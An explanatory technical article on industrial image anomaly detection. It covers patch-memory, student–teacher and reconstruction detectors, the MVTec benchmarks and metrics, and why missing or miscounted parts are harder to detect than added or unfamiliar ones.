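Autoencoders have two faults. The short code can't hold every detail, so the rebuilt image is blurry and differs from the original along edges, even when the product is perfect. An autoencoder may also learn to copy whatever it receives, including defects. Suppose two neighbouring pixels at the edge of a bottle cap have brightness values of 20 and 200, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 60 and 160, a squared error of 1,600 for each. A pale scratch elsewhere changes a pixel from 150 to 180, and the autoencoder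 rebuilds it as 175. The squared error there is only 25, so the system flags the edge of the cap and misses the scratch.

A longer code reduces an autoencoder's blur but makes copying easier, so changing the code's length doesn't solve both problems. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) shows how far autoencoders had fallen behind. On MVTec AD, one autoencoder distinguished defective pixels from normal ones with an AUROC of 87%, compared with 98.1% for the paper's own method, PatchCore.

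### Patch memory

PatchCore keeps a patch memory, a store of features from small regions of normal images, and looks for regions of a new image that match nothing in it:

1. Pass each normal image through a network trained on ImageNet and take the features from its middle layers. An image 224 pixels square gives a grid of 784 overlapping patches, each with its own list of features. The last layers would be less suitable, because their features are specialised for ImageNet's categories and no longer show exactly where things are.
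2. Average each patch's features with those of its immediate neighbours, so that they include a little of the surroundings.
3. Store the results and thin them out. Starting from one patch, repeatedly add the patch that is furthest from all those already chosen, until the memory reaches the desired size.
4. For each patch of a new image, find the distance to the nearest patch in memory. The largest of these distances is the image's novelty score.

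In symbols, the score is

*s*(*x*) = maxₚ minₘ ‖*p* − *m*‖,

where *p* runs over the patches of the image *x*, and *m* over the patches in memory. Take a memory of three normal patches with two features each, A = (1, 1), B = (4, 1) and C = (1, 5), and an image with three patches.

| Patch of the new image | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
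| (4, 1.5) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| (4, 5) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The score is 3.0, from the last patch. Each of its features is normal by itself, since B also has a first feature of 4 and C a second feature of 5, but no normal patch has both. Mapping the three distances to their patches' positions in the image shows where the defect is.

Using the largest distance makes the score sensitive to small defects. If 783 patches had a distance of 0.5 and one had a distance of 3.0, the average would be 0.503, almost the same as for a perfect product. But one odd, harmless patch can also cause a false alarm. PatchCore therefore adjusts the score according to how isolated the matching patch in memory is. A variant in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) averages the distances to the nine nearest stored patches, so a single unrepresentative one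 has less influence.

Thinning the memory makes the search faster. MVTec AD has about 240 training images per category, which yield around 190,000 patches. Keeping 1% of them cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds and lowered the AUROC only from 99.1% to 99.0%. Random thinning works less well because it can discard rare but normal appearances. Most of the full memory was redundant, since the test images used less than 30% of its patches.

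With a quarter of the patches, PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, and combining three networks raised its AUROC to 99.6%. The error count is slightly optimistic, because Roth and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test images, whereas a factory would have to set it in advance. PatchCore also does much worse when a part is missing, because the background exposed in its place closely matches normal background in memory.

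Later methods mostly changed what the memory stores or how the detector uses it. *ProCon* (2026), for example, approximates each patch with a weighted blend of stored normal patches and scores the difference.

### Students and teachers

Searching a memory takes time, which matters on a fast production line. *EfficientAD* (2023) describes a method that needs only milliseconds per image because it replaces the search with a comparison between two networks. One, the teacher, has already learned general features and stays fixed. The other, the student, is trained to reproduce the teacher's features, using only normal images of the product. Its output should match the teacher's closely on an intact surface and poorly on a scratch.

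The teacher produces 384 features at each position in a grid of 64 by 64. The novelty score at each position is the average squared difference between the two networks,

*M* = (1/384) Σ꜀ (*T*꜀ − *S*꜀)²,

where *T*꜀ and *S*꜀ are the teacher's and student's values for feature *c*. With only two features, suppose the teacher's output for an intact surface is (2.0, 1.0) and the student's is (1.9, 1.1). The score is 0.01. For a scratch, the teacher's output might be (0.5, 3.0) and the student's (1.5, 1.0), which gives a score of 2.5.

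This comparison is local, because each output depends on a small part of the image. EfficientAD therefore adds an autoencoder that compresses the whole image and then predicts the teacher's features. Its predictions are blurry even for normal images, which would otherwise cause false alarms, so the student has a second set of outputs that learn to imitate the autoencoder, including its usual blur. The blur cancels out when these outputs are compared with the autoencoder's, and any remaining difference may mean that something about the image as a whole is wrong. The final result combines the maps from the local comparison and this one.

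### Rebuilding features

*Dinomaly* (2024) returns to reconstruction, but its model rebuilds the features of a pretrained transformer instead of pixels. Blur is less of a problem because a slightly soft edge barely changes the features. Copying is still a problem, especially when one model has to inspect many kinds of product. A network that can rebuild bottles, carpets and circuit parts has learned such varied appearances that it may also rebuild a defect.

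Dinomaly makes copying harder through several simple changes. During training, it randomly sets some features to zero, so the network has to restore normal features from damaged ones instead of passing them through. It also uses a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. This attention spreads over the whole image and focuses poorly on any one spot, so the network can't easily copy a patch from itself. The network also doesn't have to match each layer of the original features separately, which makes the training target looser. At test time, the remaining difference between the original and rebuilt features marks the defect.

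The updated version in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) uses one model for all 15 categories of MVTec AD, whereas PatchCore needs a separate memory for each category. Dinomaly2 has an AUROC of 99.9% on MVTec AD and 99.3% on VisA, a similar collection.

### Harder tests

Scores this high make it hard to compare methods. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) created *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* because the leading methods' scores for outlining defects on MVTec AD and VisA often differed by less than one percentage point. The new dataset covers eight kinds of product, including cans, glass vials, rice and fruit jelly.

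Detectors score far lower on MVTec AD 2 than on MVTec AD. *Reproducing INP-Former* (November 2026) retrained INP-Former, a recent method that rebuilds features using a few examples of normal appearance from the test image. Its AUROC for whole images was 99.7% on MVTec AD but between 62% and 66% on the public test images of MVTec AD 2. Some of the drop may have occurred because the researchers shrank the images to 392 by 392 pixels, which can erase very small defects.

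Small defects are one of the main difficulties. *SuperAD* (2025) notes that some defects in MVTec AD 2 cover only a few pixels, and that AUROC can be high even when a system misses them because larger defects dominate the score. Researchers therefore prefer the pixel-level F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged pixels that are defective and *R* is the share of defective pixels that the system flags.

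Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels in an image of a million, and a system flags 300 pixels, 80 of them correctly. It has found 80% of the defect with a false alarm rate of 0.02%, which would look excellent on an ROC curve. But only 27% of the flagged pixels are defective, so the F1 score is 40%.

Changes in lighting also cause difficulty, because a detector that compares an image with stored normal ones can mistake a new shadow or reflection for a defect. *SuperADD* (2026) describes two hidden sets of test images. One uses the same lighting as the training images, and the other shows the same scenes under a mix of familiar and new lighting. MVTec keeps the correct answers for both sets on its own server, so researchers can't tune their methods to them directly.

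*RoBiS* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 51.0% under familiar lighting and 46.5% under mixed lighting. Both are about 29 points higher than the scores of older methods, including PatchCore and EfficientAD. Under familiar lighting, scores differ widely between products.

| Product | F1 score for pixels | F1 score for whole images |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Sheet metal | 71.0% | 87.7% |
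| Rice | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Fruit jelly | 53.6% | 87.4% |
| Vials | 48.7% | 84.6% |
| Cans | 1.9% | 60.9% |

RoBiS often recognises that a vial or a portion of jelly is defective without outlining the defect well, which may be enough for a factory that only needs to discard defective items. It almost completely fails to locate defects on cans. Its score of 60.9% for whole images of cans is also weak, because flagging every image would score 67% if half of them were defective.

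Rice and jelly are also difficult because normal examples differ so much. No two heaps of rice have their grains in the same places, so the detector has to allow for many arrangements and still detect one bad grain. This problem doesn't arise in much of MVTec AD, where an object such as a bottle is photographed from the same angle every time.

Real-IAD, a larger collection of manufactured parts, adds variety with photographs of each part from several angles. For six of its categories, including audio jacks, bottle caps and button batteries, *Dinomaly* reports pixel AUROCs between 98.7% and 99.7%, but the best F1 scores that any threshold could produce were between 33% and 57%. Those F1 scores are still a considerable improvement on SimpleNet, an older method, which scored 2% to 7% on the same six.

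Even the harder tests may be easier than inspection in a real factory. *ISP-AD* reports that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions. Results on them therefore overstate how well a detector will work on a production line. The paper introduces a dataset of screen-printed products with faint defects, some of them taken from the factory floor.

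## Why is a missing object harder to detect than an added one?

A patch-memory detector such as PatchCore checks whether everything in a new image resembles something in the normal images, but not whether everything in a normal image also appears in the new one. A foreign object usually fails the check because its patches match nothing in memory. A missing object leaves no patches to check, and the background in its place usually passes.

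### A tray with one pin missing

Suppose a factory packs four identical pins in a tray, one to a compartment, and a detector has one normal photograph for reference. For simplicity, each photograph has five patches, one for each compartment and one for a strip of bare plastic, and each patch has two features. In the test photograph, the fourth compartment is empty.

| Part of the tray | Reference patch | Test patch | From the test patch to the nearest reference patch | From the reference patch to the nearest test patch |
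|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment 1 | (5.0, 1.0) | (5.0, 1.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Compartment 2 | (5.2, 1.0) | (5.2, 1.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Compartment 3 | (5.0, 1.2) | (5.1, 1.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Compartment 4 | (5.2, 1.2) | (1.0, 4.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bare plastic | (1.0, 4.0) | (1.1, 4.0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Recall PatchCore's basic score, with *p* for test patches and *m* for normal ones:

*s*(*x*) = maxₚ minₘ ‖*p* − *m*‖.

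The score here is 0.1, about what a full tray would get, because the empty compartment looks like bare plastic, which is normal.

Removing a pin can even lower the score. If the fourth pin were slightly shinier than usual, with a distance of 0.4, the full tray would score 0.4 and the tray without that pin would score 0.1.

The reverse check swaps the roles of the two photographs:

*r*(*x*) = maxₘ minₚ ‖*m* − *p*‖.

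The score *r* is based on the reference patch with the worst match in the test photograph. If the fourth pin had been of a different type, with features (5.2, 8.0), *r* would be 5.7, which would be enough to detect the loss, while *s* would still be 0.1. But the pins in this tray are identical, so the missing pin's reference patch closely matches one of the other three, and *r* is also 0.1.

To find that one of several identical pins is missing, the detector must also match each test patch to only one reference patch. With four reference pins and three test pins, it then has to match one reference pin to bare plastic, at a distance of about 5.

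### What the reverse check requires

The example is easier than real inspection because it has only one reference photograph. PatchCore's memory combines patches from hundreds of photographs, and no single product contains all of them. If a factory fills bottles with three colours of juice, the memory holds patches of all three. A test that required every stored patch to be present would reject every bottle, because each bottle has only one colour. The detector needs a record of which normal patches belong together.

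Thinning the memory makes missing objects harder to detect. When Roth and colleagues thin it, they use a formula like the reverse check to make sure that every patch in the full memory lies close to one they keep. This preserves each kind of appearance but not how often it occurs. One stored pin can represent all four, and then the memory doesn't record that a tray should hold four pins.

Missing content is easier to detect in photo editing because the software has the original picture to compare with. *A Novel Semantics and Feature Preserving Perspective for Content Aware Image Retargeting* (2015) describes a measure for resized pictures that checks both "completeness", meaning that everything in the original is still there, and "coherence", meaning that resizing has introduced nothing new. An inspection system has no photograph of this particular tray from before the pin went missing.

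Matching in both directions also takes more computation. *Template Matching with Deformable Diversity Similarity* (2016) proposes matching in one direction instead and counting how many different patches serve as matches. In the tray example, two test patches share the reference's single patch of bare plastic, so at least one reference pin goes unused. In a real photograph, many patches share a match even when nothing is missing, so one unused patch would be weak evidence.

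Another approach is to match whole objects. *SAM-LAD* (2024) allows each object in the test image at most one counterpart in a reference image, which is the rule needed for the four pins. But the detector must first find the objects correctly. *EviRef* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that divides an image into parts and compares their areas and positions with those in normal images. In a dim photograph, it merged several neighbouring balls into one region, did not detect that one of them had moved, and scored the image as more normal than every normal image in the test.

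When products always lie in the same place, the detector can compare the fourth compartment with the fourth compartment of the reference, and the distance is 5.1. But products often move in ways that don't matter. Huang and colleagues' detector measures positions relative to the edges of the image, and it scored a normal tray of cookies that had been turned by about 45 degrees as more anomalous than 86% of the anomalous images in that test.

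An object can also be present but hidden. If a bag should hold two washers and the camera sees three, one is extra. If the camera sees only one, the other may be missing or may be under a screw. One clear view is enough to show that an extra object is there, but even a detector that matches objects perfectly can't confirm that an object is missing without ruling out every place it could be.

Checking for missing parts can also worsen detection where it isn't needed. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) combines patch memories with checks on a product's composition, such as counts of its parts. On MVTec AD, the patch memories alone had an AUROC of 99.1%, but adding the composition checks lowered it to 78.4%. Few defects in that collection involve composition, so the checks could add many errors while catching few defects.

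### How often the standard test included missing parts

The high scores on MVTec AD are weak evidence that a detector can find missing parts. Bergmann (2022), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization for Visual Quality Inspection*, found logical anomalies in only 37 of the dataset's 1,258 defective test images (20 of transistors, 15 of cables and 2 of capsules). These include swapped wires and faulty printing as well as missing parts. A detector could miss all 37 and still catch 97% of the defective images.

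Bergmann and his colleagues at MVTec therefore built another collection, MVTec LOCO AD, usually called MVTec LOCO. It has 3,644 images of five products. The 1,772 training images and 304 validation images are all normal. Of the 1,568 test images, 575 are normal, 432 have structural anomalies and 561 have logical anomalies.

Each product follows rules that the training images show only by example. The table gives the main ones, along with the AUROC that Huang and colleagues list for PatchCore on the logical anomalies.

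| Product | What a normal image contains | Logical test images | PatchCore, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice bottle | One of three juices at a fixed level, a matching fruit label and a second label | 142 | 83.7% |
| Breakfast box | Two tangerines and a nectarine on the left, fixed proportions of cereal and of banana chips with almonds on the right | 83 | 77.7% |
| Splicing connectors | Two connectors of the same size, joined by one cable of the right colour | 108 | 63.3% |
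| Pushpins | One pin in every compartment | 91 | 62.2% |
| Screw bag | Two washers, two nuts, one long screw and one short screw | 137 | 55.3% |

The average is 68.4%. The screw bag is the hardest, probably because its parts can lie anywhere and overlap. Examining the whole image doesn't necessarily help. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports 55.5% on the bag's logical anomalies for EfficientAD, which has an extra network for the whole image, and 56.0% for GCAD, which Bergmann designed specifically for logical anomalies.

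With structural and logical anomalies together, Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *LogiCo*, give PatchCore an AUROC of 75.6% on MVTec LOCO, compared with 99.1% on MVTec AD. More recent detectors of structural defects drop too. Dinomaly falls from 99.6% to 83.4%, and INP-Former from 99.5% to 79.3%. (Zhang and colleagues' own detector, which learns how a product's parts go together, reaches 96.3% on MVTec LOCO.)

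The exact size of PatchCore's drop is uncertain, because *CCAD* (2025) reports only 65.4% for it on MVTec LOCO. The two collections also show different products, so part of the drop may be unrelated to logical anomalies.

*VID-AD* (Nakata, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, gives a cleaner test because it contains only logical anomalies. It has 10,395 images of ten scenes, such as three oranges with two kiwifruits, or bolts, washers and nuts in separate bins. Each scene has two rules, and an anomalous image breaks one or both. The researchers photographed every scene on a white background, on two cluttered backgrounds, in low light and out of focus.

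Huang and colleagues ran PatchCore on all of these and got an average AUROC of 50.3%, about the same as guessing. The score ranged only from 49.0% to 52.8% across the five conditions, so clutter and poor light were not the cause. PaDiM, an older method that compares each patch only with normal patches from the same position, averaged 37.6%, which means it usually gave anomalous images lower anomaly scores than normal ones. EfficientAD averaged 57.2%. In one of Nakata and colleagues' examples, it responded strongly to a normal set of tools and did not clearly mark where a screw was missing from another set.

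The logical anomalies in both collections include extra, misplaced and mismatched parts as well as missing ones, and these figures average over all of them. The figures show that PatchCore does badly when every part looks normal, as the tray example predicts, but they do not show that it does worse with missing parts than with extra ones.

### Marking something that isn't there

Inspection tests often require a detector to mark the defect as well as flag the image. For a scratch, annotators outline the scratched pixels. A missing pushpin has no pixels to outline, and it could have lain anywhere in its compartment, so a detector would be right to mark either the whole compartment or a pin-sized area inside it.

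The usual measure for scratches, per-region overlap, is the share of each annotated region that the detector flags, averaged over all the regions. For MVTec LOCO, Bergmann changed it in two ways. Annotators mark every place where the missing object could have been, and the detector gets full credit once it has flagged an area as large as the object. The result is the saturated per-region overlap:

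sPRO = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min(|*A*ᵢ ∩ *P*| / *s*ᵢ, 1),

where *n* is the number of annotated regions, *A*ᵢ is one region, *P* is the set of pixels that the detector flags, and *s*ᵢ is the area that earns full credit.

Suppose an empty compartment covers 10,000 pixels and a pushpin covers 2,000. A detector that flags 1,000 pixels in the compartment scores 50%. One that flags 2,000 scores 100%, and so does one that flags all 10,000. Ordinary per-region overlap would give the three detectors 10%, 20% and 100%.

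The same method covers other logical anomalies. If two cables join a pair of connectors that should have one, nobody can say which cable is the extra one, so annotators mark both, and a system earns full credit for flagging an area the size of one cable. If a bottle of orange juice has a cherry label, annotators mark the juice and the cherry, and flagging an area the size of the cherry earns full credit.

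A detector could get a perfect sPRO by flagging every pixel. Bergmann therefore also measures the false alarm rate, the share of pixels outside the annotated regions that the detector flags, and averages sPRO over thresholds that keep this rate below 5%. Setting the area a detector must flag for full credit takes some judgement, because real pushpins vary in apparent size. In ten runs, Bergmann randomly varied these areas between 0.5 and 1.5 times their original values. The ranking of the detectors stayed the same in eight runs, and only the sixth and seventh places changed in the other two.

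By this measure, PatchCore scores 34.4% on MVTec LOCO in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

### The missing transistor

One image in MVTec AD shows a board with its transistor missing. Bergmann's student–teacher detector, a forerunner of EfficientAD, flagged nothing in it. He explains that the detector examines small windows of the image separately, and that windows showing only the board also appeared in the normal photographs, around the edges of the transistor.

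If this is correct, a wider window should help, because it would cover more of the area where the transistor ought to be. Bergmann tested three widths on images 256 pixels across. The table gives per-region overlap, averaged over false alarm rates up to 30%, for all kinds of transistor defect and for all 15 products in MVTec AD.

| Width of the window | Transistor | Average of 15 products |
|---|---|---|
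| 17 pixels | 54.0% | 86.6% |
| 33 pixels | 61.1% | 90.0% |
| 65 pixels | 70.1% | 85.7% |

The transistor score rises with every increase in window width, but the average score falls at the largest width because wide windows are worse at marking small defects. No single width is best for both a missing part and a fine scratch.

A much simpler method, the Variation Model, did register the missing transistor. It calculates each pixel's average and usual spread across the normal images, then flags pixels that fall far outside that range. The transistor always sits in the same place in the normal images, so the method effectively checks whether it is there. On MVTec LOCO, where the positions of many parts vary, the Variation Model had the lowest overall sPRO of the methods Bergmann compared.

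PatchCore fits the argument less well. Its AUROC on the transistor images was 100%, so every defective image, including those with no transistor at all, got a higher anomaly score than every normal one. Roth and colleagues don't discuss why. The most likely reason is that each of PatchCore's features draws on a wide area of the image. In normal photographs, a wide area at the centre always includes some of the transistor, so a wide area of nothing but board is new there, even though each small piece of it looks normal.

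This explanation is incomplete. An empty compartment in a box of pushpins should be new in the same way, yet PatchCore scores only 62.2% on the pushpins' logical anomalies. A pushpin is much smaller in its photograph than the transistor, and pins lie at varying positions and angles, so the features may change less when one is missing. PatchCore also locates transistor defects less precisely than it detects them. Its per-region overlap for the transistor is 83.7%, the lowest of the 15 products.

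### Are additions really easier?

An added object, if it is familiar, can be as hard to detect as a missing one. Bergmann showed this with simple drawings. Each training image had one black circle at a random place on a white background. One test image had a circle of a different colour, and another had two black circles. The student–teacher detector found the coloured circle but missed the second black one, because each black circle was normal by itself and no window was wide enough to contain both.

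A variational autoencoder, which processes the whole image, found both anomalies. It also raised many false alarms on a drawing with no anomalies, because it rebuilt even normal circles inaccurately.

The same thing happens with real products. Bergmann's GCAD combines a network that processes small windows with one that processes the whole image. The small-window network missed a stray piece of tangerine in a breakfast box, since tangerine is normal in those boxes. The whole-image network detected it because the box already had the expected two tangerines. But when a screw bag contained an extra washer, GCAD as a whole failed to mark it.

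However, some added familiar objects are easy to detect. If two pushpins share a compartment, both fit inside one window, and no window in the normal images contained two. The small-window network detected this without having learned the rule.

Deletions vary in the same way. If a bottle's cap is missing, the photograph shows the neck's bare thread, which the cap hides in every normal photograph. PatchCore should detect this as easily as a scratch, because the exposed thread matches nothing in its memory.

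| | At least one patch is unfamiliar | Every patch is familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Something is added | A metal fragment among cereal; two pushpins close together | A second black circle; a third washer in a screw bag |
| Something is missing | A bottle cap, exposing the thread | One of four pins, exposing more of the same plastic |

A patch detector can therefore detect a change only if it leaves at least one patch unlike any in the normal images. Whether the change added or removed something matters only indirectly. Patch size also matters, since the place where the transistor is missing looks familiar in a small patch but probably unfamiliar in a large one.

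Missing objects are still harder to detect on the whole, because removing an object usually exposes more of the surface already visible around it, such as a tray, a wall or a road. An added object can be anything, and most things look unlike the parts of a given product. This difference shrinks on an assembly line, where an extra part often comes from the same bin as the correct ones, so an extra washer may be as hard to detect as a missing one.

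### A similar asymmetry in human vision

People also notice something present more easily than something absent. In 1985, psychologists Anne Treisman and Janet Souther asked volunteers to search displays of circles. When one circle had a short line through it and the rest were plain, the volunteers found it quickly, and adding more plain circles barely slowed them. When the target was the only circle without a line, each additional circle made the search longer.

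Treisman and Souther proposed that early vision registers simple features across the whole scene at once. Adding a line to one of 12 plain circles changes the number of lines from zero to one, which stands out. If every circle has a line, removing one changes the number from 12 to 11, which is hardly noticeable, so people have to inspect the circles a few at a time.

This resembles the maximum in PatchCore's score, which one unfamiliar patch can raise but an absent patch cannot. The volunteers, however, knew what they were looking for, and when the quick search failed, they could use a slower one that worked. PatchCore has no slower search, and its memory does not specify what each image should contain.

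## How can a detector learn what ought to be present?

PatchCore has no record of what each image should contain, and researchers have tried several ways of giving detectors one. Some detectors hold it implicitly in a network's weights, while others use rules that a person writes.

### A narrow code for the whole image

GCAD, Bergmann's detector for logical anomalies, reduces each image from 196,608 numbers (256 × 256 pixels in three colours) to a summary of 32, which has to leave out nearly all the detail.

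1. A fixed network, already trained on ImageNet, computes features for small windows of the image.
2. A compressing network squeezes the whole image into 32 numbers and learns to reproduce those features from the numbers alone.
3. An imitating network, which has no such bottleneck, learns to copy the compressing network's output on normal images.
4. GCAD flags the places in a new image where the compressing and imitating networks disagree.

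If the cable between two splicing connectors is missing, the compressing network should still produce the features of a cable, because every training image had one and the code cannot represent its absence. The imitating network works from local detail, so it should produce something closer to bare background, and the difference between the two outputs marks where the cable ought to be.

GCAD got worse at detecting both kinds of anomaly when Bergmann made its code too narrow. A wider code improved detection of structural anomalies but slightly worsened detection of logical ones, because the extra room makes it easier to copy the input, as in an ordinary autoencoder. Another detector he tested, an autoencoder with a large built-in memory, could reconstruct the image of a circuit board without its transistor, so it failed to detect that the transistor was missing.

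But 32 numbers are too few to record the position and angle of 15 pushpins, which would take 45. Zhang and colleagues, who designed LogiCo, report that GCAD has an AUROC of 86.0% on the logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO, compared with 70% for PatchCore. GCAD does badly when parts can lie almost anywhere, and it also missed a breakfast box that had no almonds among the banana chips.

### Maps of the parts

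Other detectors first make a component map, which labels every pixel with the kind of part it shows. Suppose a normal bag of screws contains two washers, which cover 3.0% of it on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If one washer is missing, the figure falls to 1.5%, which is 15 standard deviations too low, even though every patch of the image looks normal. But the total area doesn't show where the parts are, and two overlapping washers can look like one.

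PSAD learns to draw these maps from a few images in which people have outlined the parts. CSAD makes its maps automatically, but someone has to tune the settings for each product. Both compare statistics of a new image's map with those of normal images. CSAD computes its statistics over separate regions, which preserves some information about position.

Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj (2025), in *SALAD*, argue that such statistics still discard too much. Their detector learns from the maps themselves:

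1. One pretrained model outlines the objects in each normal image. Another supplies features, which SALAD sorts into six groups. Each outlined object gets the label of the group most common inside it.
2. A small network learns to draw the resulting maps directly from photographs. Individual maps contain mistakes, but most labels are right, so the network largely learns the correct ones.
3. SALAD damages the maps by erasing parts, inserting parts from other images or pasting in random shapes. One network learns to restore the original map, and another learns to mark what changed.

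If a pushpin is missing from a new image, the restoring network should put it back in the map, and the comparison then shows where the pushpin should have been. SALAD adds the score from this comparison to two others, one from EfficientAD and one based on the average features of each kind of part. Removing the map score lowers the AUROC on logical anomalies from 96.5% to 93.0%.

### Why published scores for SALAD differ

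Across all of MVTec LOCO, including structural anomalies, SALAD's AUROC is 96.1% in its own paper but 93.2% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Most of the difference comes from logical anomalies.

| Product | SALAD's own paper, logical anomalies | Zhang and colleagues' run |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast box | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| Juice bottle | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Pushpins | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| Screw bag | 93.9% | 88.4% |
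| Splicing connectors | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| Average | 96.5% | 91.7% |

The component maps are the most likely cause. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, report that SALAD's designers released their maps for the test images but not the trained model that produces them. Using those maps and the released weights, Efe and Temizel got 96.4% on logical anomalies, almost exactly the original figure. Zhang and colleagues ran the official code but appear to have built new maps.

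Two other detectors fit this explanation. CSAD scored 96.7% in its own paper and 97.7% with its released weights, but 92.6% when Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its maps. For PSAD, they used its designers' hand-drawn outlines, and the score hardly changed, from 98.1% to 97.7%. None of these papers tests the explanation directly. If it is right, a factory using SALAD should expect a score closer to SALAD's lower figure, because the factory would have to make its own maps.

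### Matching lists of objects

*ObjectCore* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2026) describes an image as a list of objects rather than a map of pixels, which doesn't separate two washers that touch. It needs only a few normal images.

ObjectCore finds objects by giving Grounding DINO the prompt "part". At first, the object count is off by an average of 5.6 per image. ObjectCore then trains Grounding DINO further on its own imperfect detections, without penalising it for finding additional objects, and the average error falls to 0.8. A second model outlines each object, and ObjectCore averages the features inside the outline.

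For a new image, ObjectCore picks the most similar normal image and pairs the objects in the two, using each object at most once. The cost of a pair is the cosine distance between the objects' average features plus 0.1 times the difference in their sizes. Suppose the normal image shows a nectarine and two tangerines, and the new one shows a nectarine and only one tangerine. The costs might be:

| Found in the new image | Expected nectarine | Expected tangerine A | Expected tangerine B |
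|---|---|---|---|
| Nectarine | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Tangerine | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Blank row | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The blank row makes the table square, and each of its entries is the maximum possible value, taken here as 1. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the set of pairs with the lowest total. It pairs the two nectarines and matches the remaining tangerine with A, which leaves tangerine B with the blank row and therefore no partner. The total is 0.05 + 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.09. Matching the tangerine with B instead would give 1.11, and the other four arrangements total at least 1.44.

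ObjectCore then builds an anomaly map:

*A* = Σ *m*ₜ*d* + Σ *m*ᵤ + Σ *m*ₑ.

Each *m* is an outline with a value of 1 inside and 0 outside. The first sum covers matched objects and adds only their pair's *d* to the pixels inside each outline *m*ₜ. The second covers unmatched objects in the new image, and the third covers unmatched expected objects. In the example, the nectarine's pixels get 0.05 and the remaining tangerine's get 0.04. The outline of tangerine B, copied from the normal image, adds 1 to every pixel it covers, although the new photograph shows only the box there.

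The cost function has no term for position. When two tangerines are nearly identical, small differences in appearance determine which one counts as missing, so the copied outline may mark a tangerine that is still there, although the image would get a high score either way.

The final score also includes a patch comparison like PatchCore's, and averages the highest 1% of values in the map, which is 6,400 pixels in an image 800 pixels square. A missing tangerine that covered 20,000 pixels would fill all of them, but a missing washer that covered 1,600 would fill only a quarter and raise the score much less. This seems to matter little in MVTec LOCO, where using the single highest value instead changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points.

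ObjectCore's AUROC on MVTec LOCO is 80.8% with four normal images of each product, compared with 71.4% for SALAD and 63.5% for PatchCore. With one image, ObjectCore's AUROC is 72.5%. An overlooked object has the same effect as a missing one, so errors in finding objects cause false alarms. Without the additional training of Grounding DINO, the AUROC falls by 11.8 points. An average error of 0.8 objects per image is still large, because the defect can be a single missing washer.

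Another detector, LogSAD, may do better with four images. *TMUAD* (2025) reports 86.3% for it, but also reports 68.7% for PatchCore, about 5 points more than ObjectCore's paper does, so the two tests probably differ. TMUAD's own detector can miss a box that has the right number of pins but two in one compartment, because it treats the compartments as background.

### Training on synthetic mistakes

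Zhang and colleagues' LogiCo starts with a person naming the parts, for example "peach" and "orange". A pretrained image-text model labels each patch with the name that fits best. LogiCo then replaces the features of every patch with the average for its component, which removes texture but keeps the layout, and makes four kinds of mistake in these simplified images:

- Deletion replaces a component with the background next to it.
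- Erasure removes only some of a component, such as one of several separate pieces.
- Addition copies a component to another place.
- Replacement turns one component into another.

In LogiCo, a network learns to restore the features of the original photograph. When a screw is missing from a new image, the network should produce a screw's features where the image shows only the bag, and LogiCo flags the difference. Two other networks look for structural defects and for wrong amounts of a component.

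LogiCo averages 96.3% AUROC on MVTec LOCO, with 96.5% for logical anomalies and 96.0% for structural ones. It also scores 99.6% on MVTec AD, so it can check composition and still find scratches well. LogiCo can work with fairly rough component maps. It reached 98.9% on the bottles even though the image-text model struggled to distinguish the juices.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the mistakes used in training.

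| Synthetic mistakes | AUROC, logical anomalies |
|---|---|
| Deletion only | 85.7% |
| Replacement only | 88.5% |
| Erasure only | 90.3% |
| Addition only | 93.4% |
| Addition, erasure and replacement | 96.3% |
| All four | 96.5% |

Surprisingly, deletion helps least, but erasure covers many of the same cases. Taking one of two washers out of a bag counts as erasure because some of the component remains. The pattern differs in SALAD, where leaving out the erased parts lowered the AUROC on logical anomalies by 1.0 point and leaving out the inserted parts lowered it by 0.6.

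Researchers rarely report separate results for missing, extra and misplaced parts, but Zhang and colleagues do for the breakfast box, with and without the network that checks amounts.

| Kind of anomaly | Without the check on amounts | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count | 90.1% | 99.5% |
| Misplaced part | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Missing part | 99.3% | almost 100% |

Here, missing parts were the easiest to detect and wrong counts the hardest. This suggests that a detector that works with named components can easily spot when a whole kind of part is absent, but that counting remains difficult. The evidence is thin, though, because MVTec LOCO has only 83 logical anomalies for this product, and the fruit always lies on the same side. LogiCo still performs worst on the screw bag, scoring 91.2% for logical anomalies.

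Across all five products, the check on amounts raised the AUROC for detecting logical anomalies from 90.1% to 96.5%, but lowered the score for locating them (sPRO) from 68.1% to 63.6%. The check can detect that a bag has the wrong amount of washer without showing where the error is.

Efe and Temizel introduce errors into photographs instead of maps. A person describes the product, and a language model turns the description into 20 possible violations, such as "One compartment contains no pushpin". An image editor applies one violation to each normal photograph, and people check the results. Some edits were hard to produce. Too few of the pictures meant to show a bag with exactly three washers were valid, for example, so the researchers dropped that violation.

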